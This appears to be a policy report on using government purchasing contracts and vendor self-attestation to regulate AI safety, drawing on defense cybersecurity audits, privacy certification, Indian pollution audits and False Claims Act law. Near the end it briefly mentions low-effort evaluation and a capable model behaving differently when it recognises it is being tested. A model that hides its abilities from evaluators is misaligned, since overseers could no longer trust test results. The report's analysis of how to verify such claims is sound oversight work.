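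The part of the clause most relevant to AI safety gives a vendor seven calendar days to tell the government about a significant change that makes a model more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or reduces its performance. A vendor that weakened a model's guardrails without telling the government would be breaking its contract, which it might not be under a general attestation to the NIST framework. But the clause doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a vendor wouldn't have to report guardrails that were weak from the start.

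The government can also run its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. These tests let agencies check vendors' claims, though the clause leaves agencies to decide what to test and what counts as a failure.

Attestation has a small role in GSA's AI contract clause. A vendor can use attestations from its subcontractors as part of its proof of compliance, and it must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use for many routine purchases.

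Suppliers had a lot of influence over the text. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that by June GSA had already dropped a requirement to use only American AI and narrowed the rights it wanted over vendors' systems. The June draft still required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies with major objections to that draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

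GSA then removed most of the language about those principles. Vendors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to build models that give accurate and objective answers and admit uncertainty. Some of these changes were sensible, but they show that vendors can negotiate a buyer's terms. A strict AI safety attestation would face the same pressure, probably from the same companies.

### What a president can require

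Presidents usually impose conditions on contractors under the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets them set policies for carrying it out. The act's purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. When someone challenges a condition, the courts ask how closely it is linked to that purpose.

The nearest precedent for an AI attestation dates from 1978, when President Carter asked companies to follow voluntary limits on wages and prices and told agencies to require contractors to certify that they complied. Companies that didn't could lose contracts worth more than $5 million. Like Microsoft's proposal, this made a voluntary standard a condition of sale and relied on companies to certify their own compliance. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the requirement in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) because lower prices would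 probably save the government money.

Courts were less willing to let the president use federal contracts to require COVID-19 vaccination. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to include terms in their contracts requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. Several states sued over the order.

| Appeals court | Ruling on the mandate | Main reason |
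|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, August 2022 | Probably unlawful | Congress had not clearly authorized a health rule this broad |
| Fifth Circuit, December 2022 | Probably unlawful | The question was too important to rest on the act's general wording |
| Sixth Circuit, January 2023 | Probably unlawful | The act is about the government's purchasing system, not the efficiency of contractors' workforces |
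| Ninth Circuit, April 2023 | Lawful | The president could reasonably expect fewer absences and delays |

Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, before the Supreme Court could settle the disagreement, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its ruling because the case was moot. The courts split again over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors, but the two that had disagreed most about the mandate switched sides. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the wage in 2024, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2025. This makes it hard to predict how a given court would treat a new condition.

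An attestation about a product the government is buying should be fairly safe from legal challenge. If the housing program from the earlier example wrongly rejects families, the agency has to pay for appeals and corrections, so a rule about testing the program is obviously linked to efficiency. A requirement that the vendor follow the NIST framework across its whole business would be more vulnerable. An order barring a contractor from training any frontier model without certain safety measures, including models it never sells to the government, would be the most vulnerable. It would look a lot like the vaccine mandate, because the president would be using contracts to control conduct that has little to do with the purchase.

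This limits how far purchasing can reduce the largest risks, since some of them arise during training and internal use. Congress could avoid most of the problem by passing a statute, as Smith suggested, because the condition would no longer depend on the Procurement Act. The condition would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt its view on prostitution. Requiring contractors to state facts about a safety test would be much easier to defend than requiring them to profess a belief.

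Conditions based on an executive order also tend to change with the president. Biden's wage rule lasted until March 2025, when Trump revoked it. A year later Trump issued Executive Order 14398, which GSA summarises as telling agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity programs. An AI attestation created by executive order could easily disappear, as the software security mandate did, or return with different content.

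### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Arguments for regulating through purchasing generally assume that the buyer wants safer AI. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

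In February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

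The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the department's systems and couldn't see how the military was using Claude. Removing the restrictions wouldn't have changed the model, but it would have ended the department's commitment not to use Claude for these purposes.

The department's best argument is that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military uses of its model, because elected officials are responsible for military operations and Congress can ban a use if it thinks the law is too permissive. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to request exceptions. He also wrote that the company might alter or disable its model during a war, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

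Anthropic raised two kinds of objection. It argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, a policy view that officials can reasonably reject. It also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This is a manufacturer's warning about the limits of its product, and a careful buyer should want to hear it. If refusing a use can lead to a government-wide ban, other developers have a strong reason to withhold such warnings.

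The dispute went to two courts because the department had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law in that case did not let Hegseth stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

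On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security. The panel found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

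Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the department could still reject its restrictions by buying only from companies that accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The California court also accepted that the department is free to choose its vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

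GSA tried something similar for civilian agencies. Its March draft sought a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have stopped systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes these terms as major practical concerns for contractors whose products have built-in safety guardrails. GSA had removed both by June. Suppliers' bargaining power protected safeguards here, but it could also weaken a requirement that makes AI safer.

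A statute could reduce this danger by setting minimum requirements that agencies may not waive, such as testing a model for its intended use. Congress would have to decide whether to include the military, where the pressure to drop restrictions has been strongest. If it exempted national security systems, as the two OMB memoranda do, the requirements would not cover much of what Anthropic and the department argued about.

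### California and other states

California has gone further than the federal government towards an AI safety attestation. Under guidelines that followed a 2023 order by Governor Newsom, companies bidding for state contracts have to disclose generative AI in their products, and state officials assess its risks before buying. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to recommend, within 120 days, new certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These certifications would resemble Microsoft's 2023 proposal but cover few of the dangers specific to frontier models.

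The order also responded to the federal action against Anthropic by directing California's information security chief to review federal supply chain risk labels independently, so that the state could keep buying from a company whose label it found unjustified. A developer that loses federal business over its restrictions might therefore keep a large state customer, though state sales could hardly replace the billions that Anthropic said were at risk.

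Smaller governments can gain some bargaining power by asking for the same things. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, publishes a standard fact sheet on which vendors describe an AI system's training data, performance and known limits. Hundreds of public agencies have joined the coalition. A vendor that has filled in the form for one city can easily reuse it for another, which makes the request harder to refuse. However, the form doesn't set a minimum standard.

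Federal law also limits what states can do as buyers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was adding its own punishment to a federal scheme. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because the law conflicted with federal sanctions. A rule about the AI products a state buys should be less likely to be struck down than one that tries to punish a developer's conduct elsewhere, especially if Congress passes a federal AI law. In a December 2025 order, Trump called for federal legislation that would override state AI laws but not states' rules for their own AI purchases.

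## Do organizations attest truthfully?

Outsiders checking organizations' statements about their own compliance have often found a large share of those statements wrong. Some organizations probably lied, but others misread the requirement or had never tested whether they met it. The Pentagon has long dealt with this problem, because for years it took contractors' word about their cybersecurity and inspected them only occasionally. The published cases probably overstate how common false statements are, since auditors and researchers tend to look where they already suspect trouble.

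### What the Pentagon found when it looked

Defense contractors hold a lot of "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings of a weapon, which isn't secret but would still help an adversary. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting 110 security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. Until late 2020, a bidder generally only had to state that it met them.

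In 2018 the secretary of defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were complying. For the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They ruled out 17, for example because a contract had expired or the company kept no controlled unclassified information on its own networks. They assessed the other nine and one contractor from an earlier audit, and found inconsistent security controls throughout the group.

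| Security measure | Contractors that fell short, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Locking idle sessions and limiting failed logins | 8 |
| Multi-factor login | 7 |
| Strong passwords | 7 |
| Fixing known weaknesses in good time | 6 |
| Protecting data on removable media | 6 |
| Producing and reviewing activity reports | 3 |
| Limiting each user's access to what the job requires | 3 |

The auditors did not choose the companies at random, so their sample can't be used to calculate a failure rate for all 12,075. Some of the findings also depend on how strictly one reads the standard. The auditors recommended 15-character passwords and a lock after 15 minutes of inactivity, but the Pentagon's chief information office replied that government-wide rules prohibited it from demanding either. The finding on multi-factor login is stronger, because the standard plainly requires it.

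The companies' explanations sound more like mistaken beliefs than fraud. A system administrator at one company said that multi-factor login caused financial hardship for small businesses and wasn't standard among them, although the company's contract required it. An official at another thought strong physical security at its building made multi-factor login unnecessary. The Pentagon had done little to correct such beliefs. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

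From November 2020, companies bidding for new contracts that involved this information had to score themselves. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. Other companies lose one, three or five points for most of the requirements they miss, so a company that misses many can score well below zero. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns these scores a confidence level of "Low" because the companies generate them. In a 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that weaknesses could go undetected under existing contracts because the new rule did not apply to them.

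The department also has its own assessors, who had examined 357 companies by October 2024, including the largest contractors. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, by two of these assessors (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists the ten requirements that companies most often failed. Encryption validated to a federal standard came first and multi-factor login second, followed by basic work such as fixing software flaws and scanning for weaknesses.

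This suggests that a precise requirement isn't enough to get a truthful statement. Whether a company uses multi-factor login is about as clear as a question on a security form can be, yet three years after the inspector general's audit, multi-factor login was still near the top of the list of failures. A precise requirement makes false statements easier to detect only if someone checks them.

### The move to outside assessment, and back again

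The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from a "self-attestation" model of security, according to the rule that established it, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). CMMC mostly kept the existing security requirements and changed who checks them.

| Level | What it protects | Check under the original plan | Check that contracts may require now |
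|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about a federal contract (15 requirements) | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (110 requirements) | An accredited outside assessor for most contracts, self-assessment for the rest | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive of this information (further requirements) | Government assessors | None at this level |

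At Levels 1 and 2, the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. A company at Level 2 can start work with some requirements unmet if it scores at least 80%, but it must meet the rest within 180 days.

Phase 1, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have brought in the outside assessors a year later, but on 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended it and started a review of the whole program. Officials told contracting staff to remove the requirements for outside and government assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, the law blog Byte Back (2026) reported. The department says it will enforce the 110 requirements through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". By late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for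 DoD with CMMC* (2026), but Phase 2 was still suspended.

The Pentagon spent seven years trying to stop relying on contractors' self-assessments, then went back to them. It cited cost and the fear that small companies would leave defense work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). It did not cite evidence that self-assessments had become more accurate.

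Outside assessments were expensive, and there were too few assessors to do them. The law firm Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites official estimates that the assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each between $104,670 and $117,768. One round would therefore cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion, or around $3 billion a year if each business were assessed every three years. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100 assessors, while experts thought the program needed thousands. To cover 76,000 businesses in three years, each of the 100 would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year.

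The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a different argument, that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes a company on one day while threats keep changing. This is true, but it is an odd reason to prefer self-assessment, which at Level 2 also happens only every three years. Davies wants to move towards continuous checks, which would solve this problem if the department can build them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that more than half of over 1,100 responses to the review supported the pause. Outside assessors asked how the government would now prove that contractors follow its rules. They have an interest in the answer, but Davies agreed that the department still had to resolve the question.

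Contractors seem unsure whether their own scores are accurate. CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, commissioned a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026, two months before the suspension. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average self-assigned score had risen from +33 to +51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy had fallen from 89% to 65%. Confidence may have fallen because companies had started to read the requirements more carefully, with outside assessments only six months away.

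The scores also suggest that many contractors are fairly candid. A company that reports +51 is admitting to serious gaps, since the CMMC minimum is 88. If the form allowed only "yes" or "no", the same company would have to choose between losing the contract and overstating its security. Companies therefore probably answer more honestly when they can report a score or, as the federal software form allowed, submit a remediation plan.

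Outside assessors fail some companies. MeriTalk reported a study in which only 63% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all of them had paid a specialist firm to help them prepare. Companies that volunteer for an early assessment are probably better prepared than average, so the failure rate among other contractors would likely be higher.

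The Pentagon could also assess a random sample of contractors, which would cost far less than assessing all of them. Whether this would deter false statements depends on the size of the penalty. Contractors in CyberSheath's survey spent an average of $155,204 a year on compliance. Suppose a company avoids all of that for three years by falsely claiming to comply:

Money saved: 3 × $155,204 ≈ $466,000

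Penalty needed if the chance of discovery is 10%: $466,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ $4.7 million

Penalty needed if the chance is 0.5%: $466,000 ÷ 0.005 ≈ $93 million

By 2024, government assessors had examined 357 of the 76,000 companies, or just under 0.5%. They chose companies by priority rather than at random, so a small supplier's chance of being examined was even lower. A penalty of $93 million would bankrupt most small suppliers, and no court is likely to impose it for weak passwords. Examining 10% of the companies would bring the penalty down to a realistic size, and one round would cost about $800 million to $900 million at the official prices.

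### Privacy promises and hiring tools

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. Starting in 2000, American companies could receive such data under the Safe Harbor scheme if they certified to the Commerce Department each year that they followed seven privacy principles. In 2008, Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, examined every entry on the department's list. Of the 1,597 entries, many were duplicates or had lapsed, which left 1,109 organizations.

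Connolly then checked their public privacy policies against one basic principle, which required an independent and affordable way to pursue complaints. Only 348 organizations, or 31%, passed. Another 206 falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

The review covered the whole list, which makes it stronger than most evidence on self-certification. But it examined only what companies published, and a company with a perfect policy could still have misused people's data. Commerce could have done the same inexpensive review itself by reading the companies' websites. Companies also had little to fear from making a false claim, because the Federal Trade Commission, which was supposed to punish false claims, did not bring its first case under the scheme until 2009.

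The European Court of Justice struck down the decision behind Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance. The court did not object to self-certification itself, but held that the reliability of such a system depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. Safe Harbor can fairly be said to have lacked these.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools gives companies even more discretion. Since July 2023, employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, but the law doesn't limit the difference.

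Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because they couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides that the law doesn't. This gives employers with embarrassing audit results a good reason to decide that they aren't covered.

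In December 2025 the state comptroller's office published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This may be the most useful finding in the New York evidence, because two sets of checkers examined the same companies. The city had also waited for complaints, and received only two in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain about it. Families turned down by the housing program in the earlier example would have the same problem.

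### Promises by AI companies

The closest evidence on frontier developers concerns eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House, which include testing models before release and protecting model weights. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and nine more joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures.

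"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" used public disclosures to score 16 companies on how well they kept the commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers scored disclosure, so their results don't show that the 11 companies broke their word. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But the study does show that two years after the promises, an outsider couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept the one on weight security. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. For weight security, a confidential inspection would probably work better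 than publication. It would also resemble the outside assessments that the Pentagon had planned for its contractors.

### When the company pays its assessor

Outside assessment can fail as badly as self-attestation. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where large polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

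Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half of the plants under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- a separate team repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, without warning;
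- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had independent teams measure pollution at plants under both systems. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many auditors had written down a number just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

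Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, but kept understating pollution at plants that had hired them directly. So the problem was mainly the incentive, and choosing more honest or more skilled auditors would have done little to fix it.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This is some of the strongest evidence that more accurate reporting improves conduct. But the trial changed who did the reporting, and the plants also knew that a regulator would see the true readings and could act on them. The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

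CMMC's outside assessors would have worked under a system closer to Gujarat's old one, because each contractor chooses and pays its own assessor. A cloud company that wants FedRAMP authorization does the same. Both American programs have protections that Gujarat lacked, such as accreditation of assessors, and the Pentagon's own staff assess the firms that assess contractors. The share of contractors that failed at the first attempt suggests that CMMC assessors weren't simply approving their clients. Still, if assessors had started competing for tens of thousands of small businesses, a reputation for leniency would have helped them win clients.

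Frontier AI is more exposed to this problem. Few outside groups can evaluate a frontier model, and they generally depend on the developer for access. A developer unhappy with an evaluator can give it less access or choose another next time. To copy the Gujarat design, an agency such as NIST could keep a list of approved evaluators, randomly assign one to each model, pay it from fees collected from all developers, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, random assignment wouldn't hide anyone's identity or remove every conflict of interest, but it would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

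### Does signing a statement change behaviour?

Supporters of attestation often argue that an executive who has to sign will ask harder questions before signing. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited.

The biggest test was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies personally certify their financial reports. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the law passed, companies manipulated their accounts less but changed real business decisions more to reach profit targets. For example, a company might cut research spending or offer discounts to bring sales forward. Auditors find this second kind of manipulation much harder to challenge.

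Nobody can credit the signature alone for the improvement, because the same law created a new regulator for auditors and required checks on companies' internal controls, and the Enron scandal had just made people more careful. The shift from one kind of manipulation to the other is still a warning for AI. If executives must certify a particular test, a company may work hard on that test and less on risks the form doesn't mention.

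Having people sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom does not appear to make their answers more truthful. Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that it did, and some government agencies adopted the practice. The researchers then found no effect in a larger study published in 2020, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after others showed that data in its main field experiment were fabricated.

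Organizations that make unenforced promises can even perform worse than those that make none. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a set of environmental principles that American chemical companies adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Between 1987 and 1996, members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The program had no outside checks at the time, and companies with poor records may have joined to benefit from the reputation of better ones.

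Checks seem to make promises more effective. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that had committed to police their own environmental compliance, and found that they were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. In a small example from the Pentagon's 2019 audit, one contractor whose network did not support multi-factor login set it up while the auditors were still there.

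At most, this evidence supports the claim that a signature helps when the signer expects someone to check. Naming a responsible executive is still useful because investigators then know whom to ask. By late 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General had helped with five fraud investigations into contractors' cybersecurity, according to a JD Supra legal summary of the office's report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

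### Which AI safety statements could an agency trust?

Tax returns, a form of self-attestation, suggest that truthfulness also depends on whether the government can check a claim against another source. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that people leave about 1% of wages off their returns, where employers report the wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. For income that nobody else reports, such as a small trader's cash sales, the figure is about 55%. Many of the same people report both kinds of income and know which numbers the IRS can compare with someone else's, so the difference has little to do with their honesty.

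For AI developers that rent their computing, the cloud provider is the obvious outside source for checking an attestation. If a developer attested to the size of its largest training run, an agency could compare the answer with the provider's billing records. Microsoft's proposals to license cloud providers and require self-attestation would reinforce each other in this way, though Microsoft didn't present them that way in 2023. The comparison would work only for statements about activities that show up in the bills.

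An agency should therefore trust a statement most when the requirement is definite, someone other than the signer holds a record of the facts, and there is a realistic chance that an assessor the signer didn't choose will repeat the check. New York's experience also supports letting the agency, not the vendor, decide which systems the requirement covers. Statements were not very reliable under Safe Harbor, which had definite requirements but almost no checking, or under Gujarat's old system, where the people who did the compulsory outside checks depended on the plants.

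The cases differ in how much they can tell us about AI.

| Case | What carries over to AI | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | Statements about security, including the protection of model weights; assessors already know how to test these | A secure developer can still build a dangerous model |
| Safe Harbor | A public list of certified companies goes stale unless someone maintains it | Anyone could read a privacy policy online, but most records of AI tests are private |
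| New York's hiring law | Companies may decide that a rule doesn't cover them | An agency knows which AI products it buys, whereas the city couldn't see which tools employers used |
| White House commitments | Many of the same companies, and similar promises | The promises were voluntary and the study measured disclosure |
| Gujarat | Who chooses, pays and rechecks the assessor | A second team can measure smoke again with standard equipment |

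The last limitation matters most for frontier models. If a second team in Gujarat found twice as much dust as the auditor had reported, the auditor had probably cheated or been careless. Results for AI models are much less stable, because they depend on how hard the evaluator tries to bring out the model's abilities. Suppose a developer attests that its model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside evaluator gets 35% by giving the same model better tools and more attempts. Both could be honest, so an agency couldn't call the first statement false. A developer that wanted a low number could get one by not trying very hard.

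Unlike dust, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so even a careful developer can truthfully report a misleading result.

For now, an agency could reasonably rely on attestation, with random checks, for security measures and for simple products such as the housing program, where it can rerun the test on its own files. For dangerous capabilities, it would do better to ask developers to attest only to which version they tested, with which tools, how many attempts they allowed, and what happened. Another team can check those facts against the logs. Whether the results mean the model is safe enough to use is a judgement, and the agency shouldn't leave it to the company selling the model.

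## What happens when an attestation is false?

Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost. An employee who knows about the lie can start the lawsuit and keep part of the proceeds, which is how most of the recent cybersecurity cases began. The law works fairly well against definite statements about security. It would be much weaker against a vague statement about managing AI risk, and weaker still against a developer that charges agencies almost nothing to use its model.

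### What the government has to prove

Congress passed the Act in 1863 because suppliers had cheated the Union Army. It is a civil law, so the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. In an attestation case, it would have to prove that someone asked for federal money, that a statement connected with the request was false, that the company knew it was false, and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay.

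A company makes a claim for money when it sends an invoice after signing an attestation, not when it signs. The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *False claims*, also makes a company liable if it knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim. Suppose the vendor of HomeRank, the invented housing program in the earlier example, sells through a reseller. If the vendor fakes its test results and the reseller bills the agency, the vendor can be liable even though it never billed the government itself. But a developer with no federal customers makes no claims, whatever it tells the public about its models.

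An attestation is easy to prove false when a vendor reports an error rate of 4.1% and its own logs show 9%. A statement can also be false because of what it leaves out. The leading case is *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually called *Escobar* after the family that brought it. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager who had been a patient at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, died after a seizure in 2009. Her mother and stepfather then learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her had the proper licence. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor and disabled people, using codes for specific therapies and job titles, without mentioning the missing licences. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that such bills can be false because they are misleading half-truths.

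The HomeRank vendor would be in a similar position if it ran five tests and reported only the best one. Every number in its statement could be correct, but an agency would reasonably take the result as typical. The Court did not decide whether an invoice with no details about the goods implies that the supplier has followed all the rules. An agency would therefore be safer requiring vendors to repeat the important facts when they bill.

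*Escobar* is also the main decision on materiality, the question of whether the falsehood mattered. Thomas called the standard "demanding". A falsehood isn't material merely because the contract labels the requirement a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay. In his example, a health contractor that promised to use American-made staplers but used foreign ones would not automatically commit fraud by failing to mention it, even if the contract let the government withhold payment. But a company that sells the government guns that don't shoot can't excuse itself by saying the contract never required them to shoot.

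If officials pay a claim in full even though they actually know that the supplier broke a requirement, the payment is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. The Supreme Court sent *Escobar* back to the appeals court, which found the family's complaint strong enough to proceed under this test, according to Justia's case summary, *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016).

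The Act covers a company that knows its statement is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The leading decision on knowledge is the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Whistleblowers alleged that two pharmacy chains had reported their higher retail prices to public health programs as "usual and customary" prices, although they offered customers discounts. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Court unanimously rejected this defense because knowledge under the Act depends on what the company itself believed when it submitted the claim.

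Under this rule, a defense contractor that sincerely misread a security requirement would probably not be liable. A contractor that signed without checking, despite being aware of a serious risk that the statement was false, could be.

A company that loses a False Claims Act case pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025, that penalty was between about $14,300 and $28,600.

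### Whistleblower suits

The Act lets private people sue in the government's name, in cases called *qui tam* suits. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. Courts often extend this period, sometimes by years. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

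This suits attestations well, because the evidence that one is false is usually inside the company. An agency that buys a program can't see a test that the vendor left out of its report, but the engineer who ran the test knows about it.

But the government keeps control of these suits and can end one it dislikes. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She later alleged that Pfizer had given regulators fabricated or manipulated data. The government at first stayed out of her lawsuit, then asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden agencies. In November 2026 a federal appeals court agreed that the government could do this. Judge Don Willett wrote in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026) that the claims "remain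 the Government's to control".

An administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly could use the same power against a suit over a safety attestation. Jackson also lost a claim that her employer had illegally fired her, because the trial court found that she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in activity the Act protects or that her employer knew about it. An AI engineer who warns a manager that a model is unsafe could have the same difficulty, because the Act protects efforts to stop fraud on the government, not safety complaints in general.

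Companies have also challenged whistleblower suits as unconstitutional. They argue that the Constitution lets only the president and properly appointed officers enforce federal law, and that a whistleblower is neither. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted this argument in *Zafirov*, a Medicare case. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the ruling, holding that a whistleblower isn't a government officer because the role lasts for only one case and so isn't permanent enough.

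The Eleventh Circuit's ruling did not settle whether qui tam suits are constitutional. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, a law firm's analysis, the court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the trial judge, and a similar challenge is pending in the Fifth Circuit. Another challenge, over a $1.64 billion award, reached the Third Circuit, which has referred it to mediation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about these suits, but in May 2026 the Court declined to take up the question.

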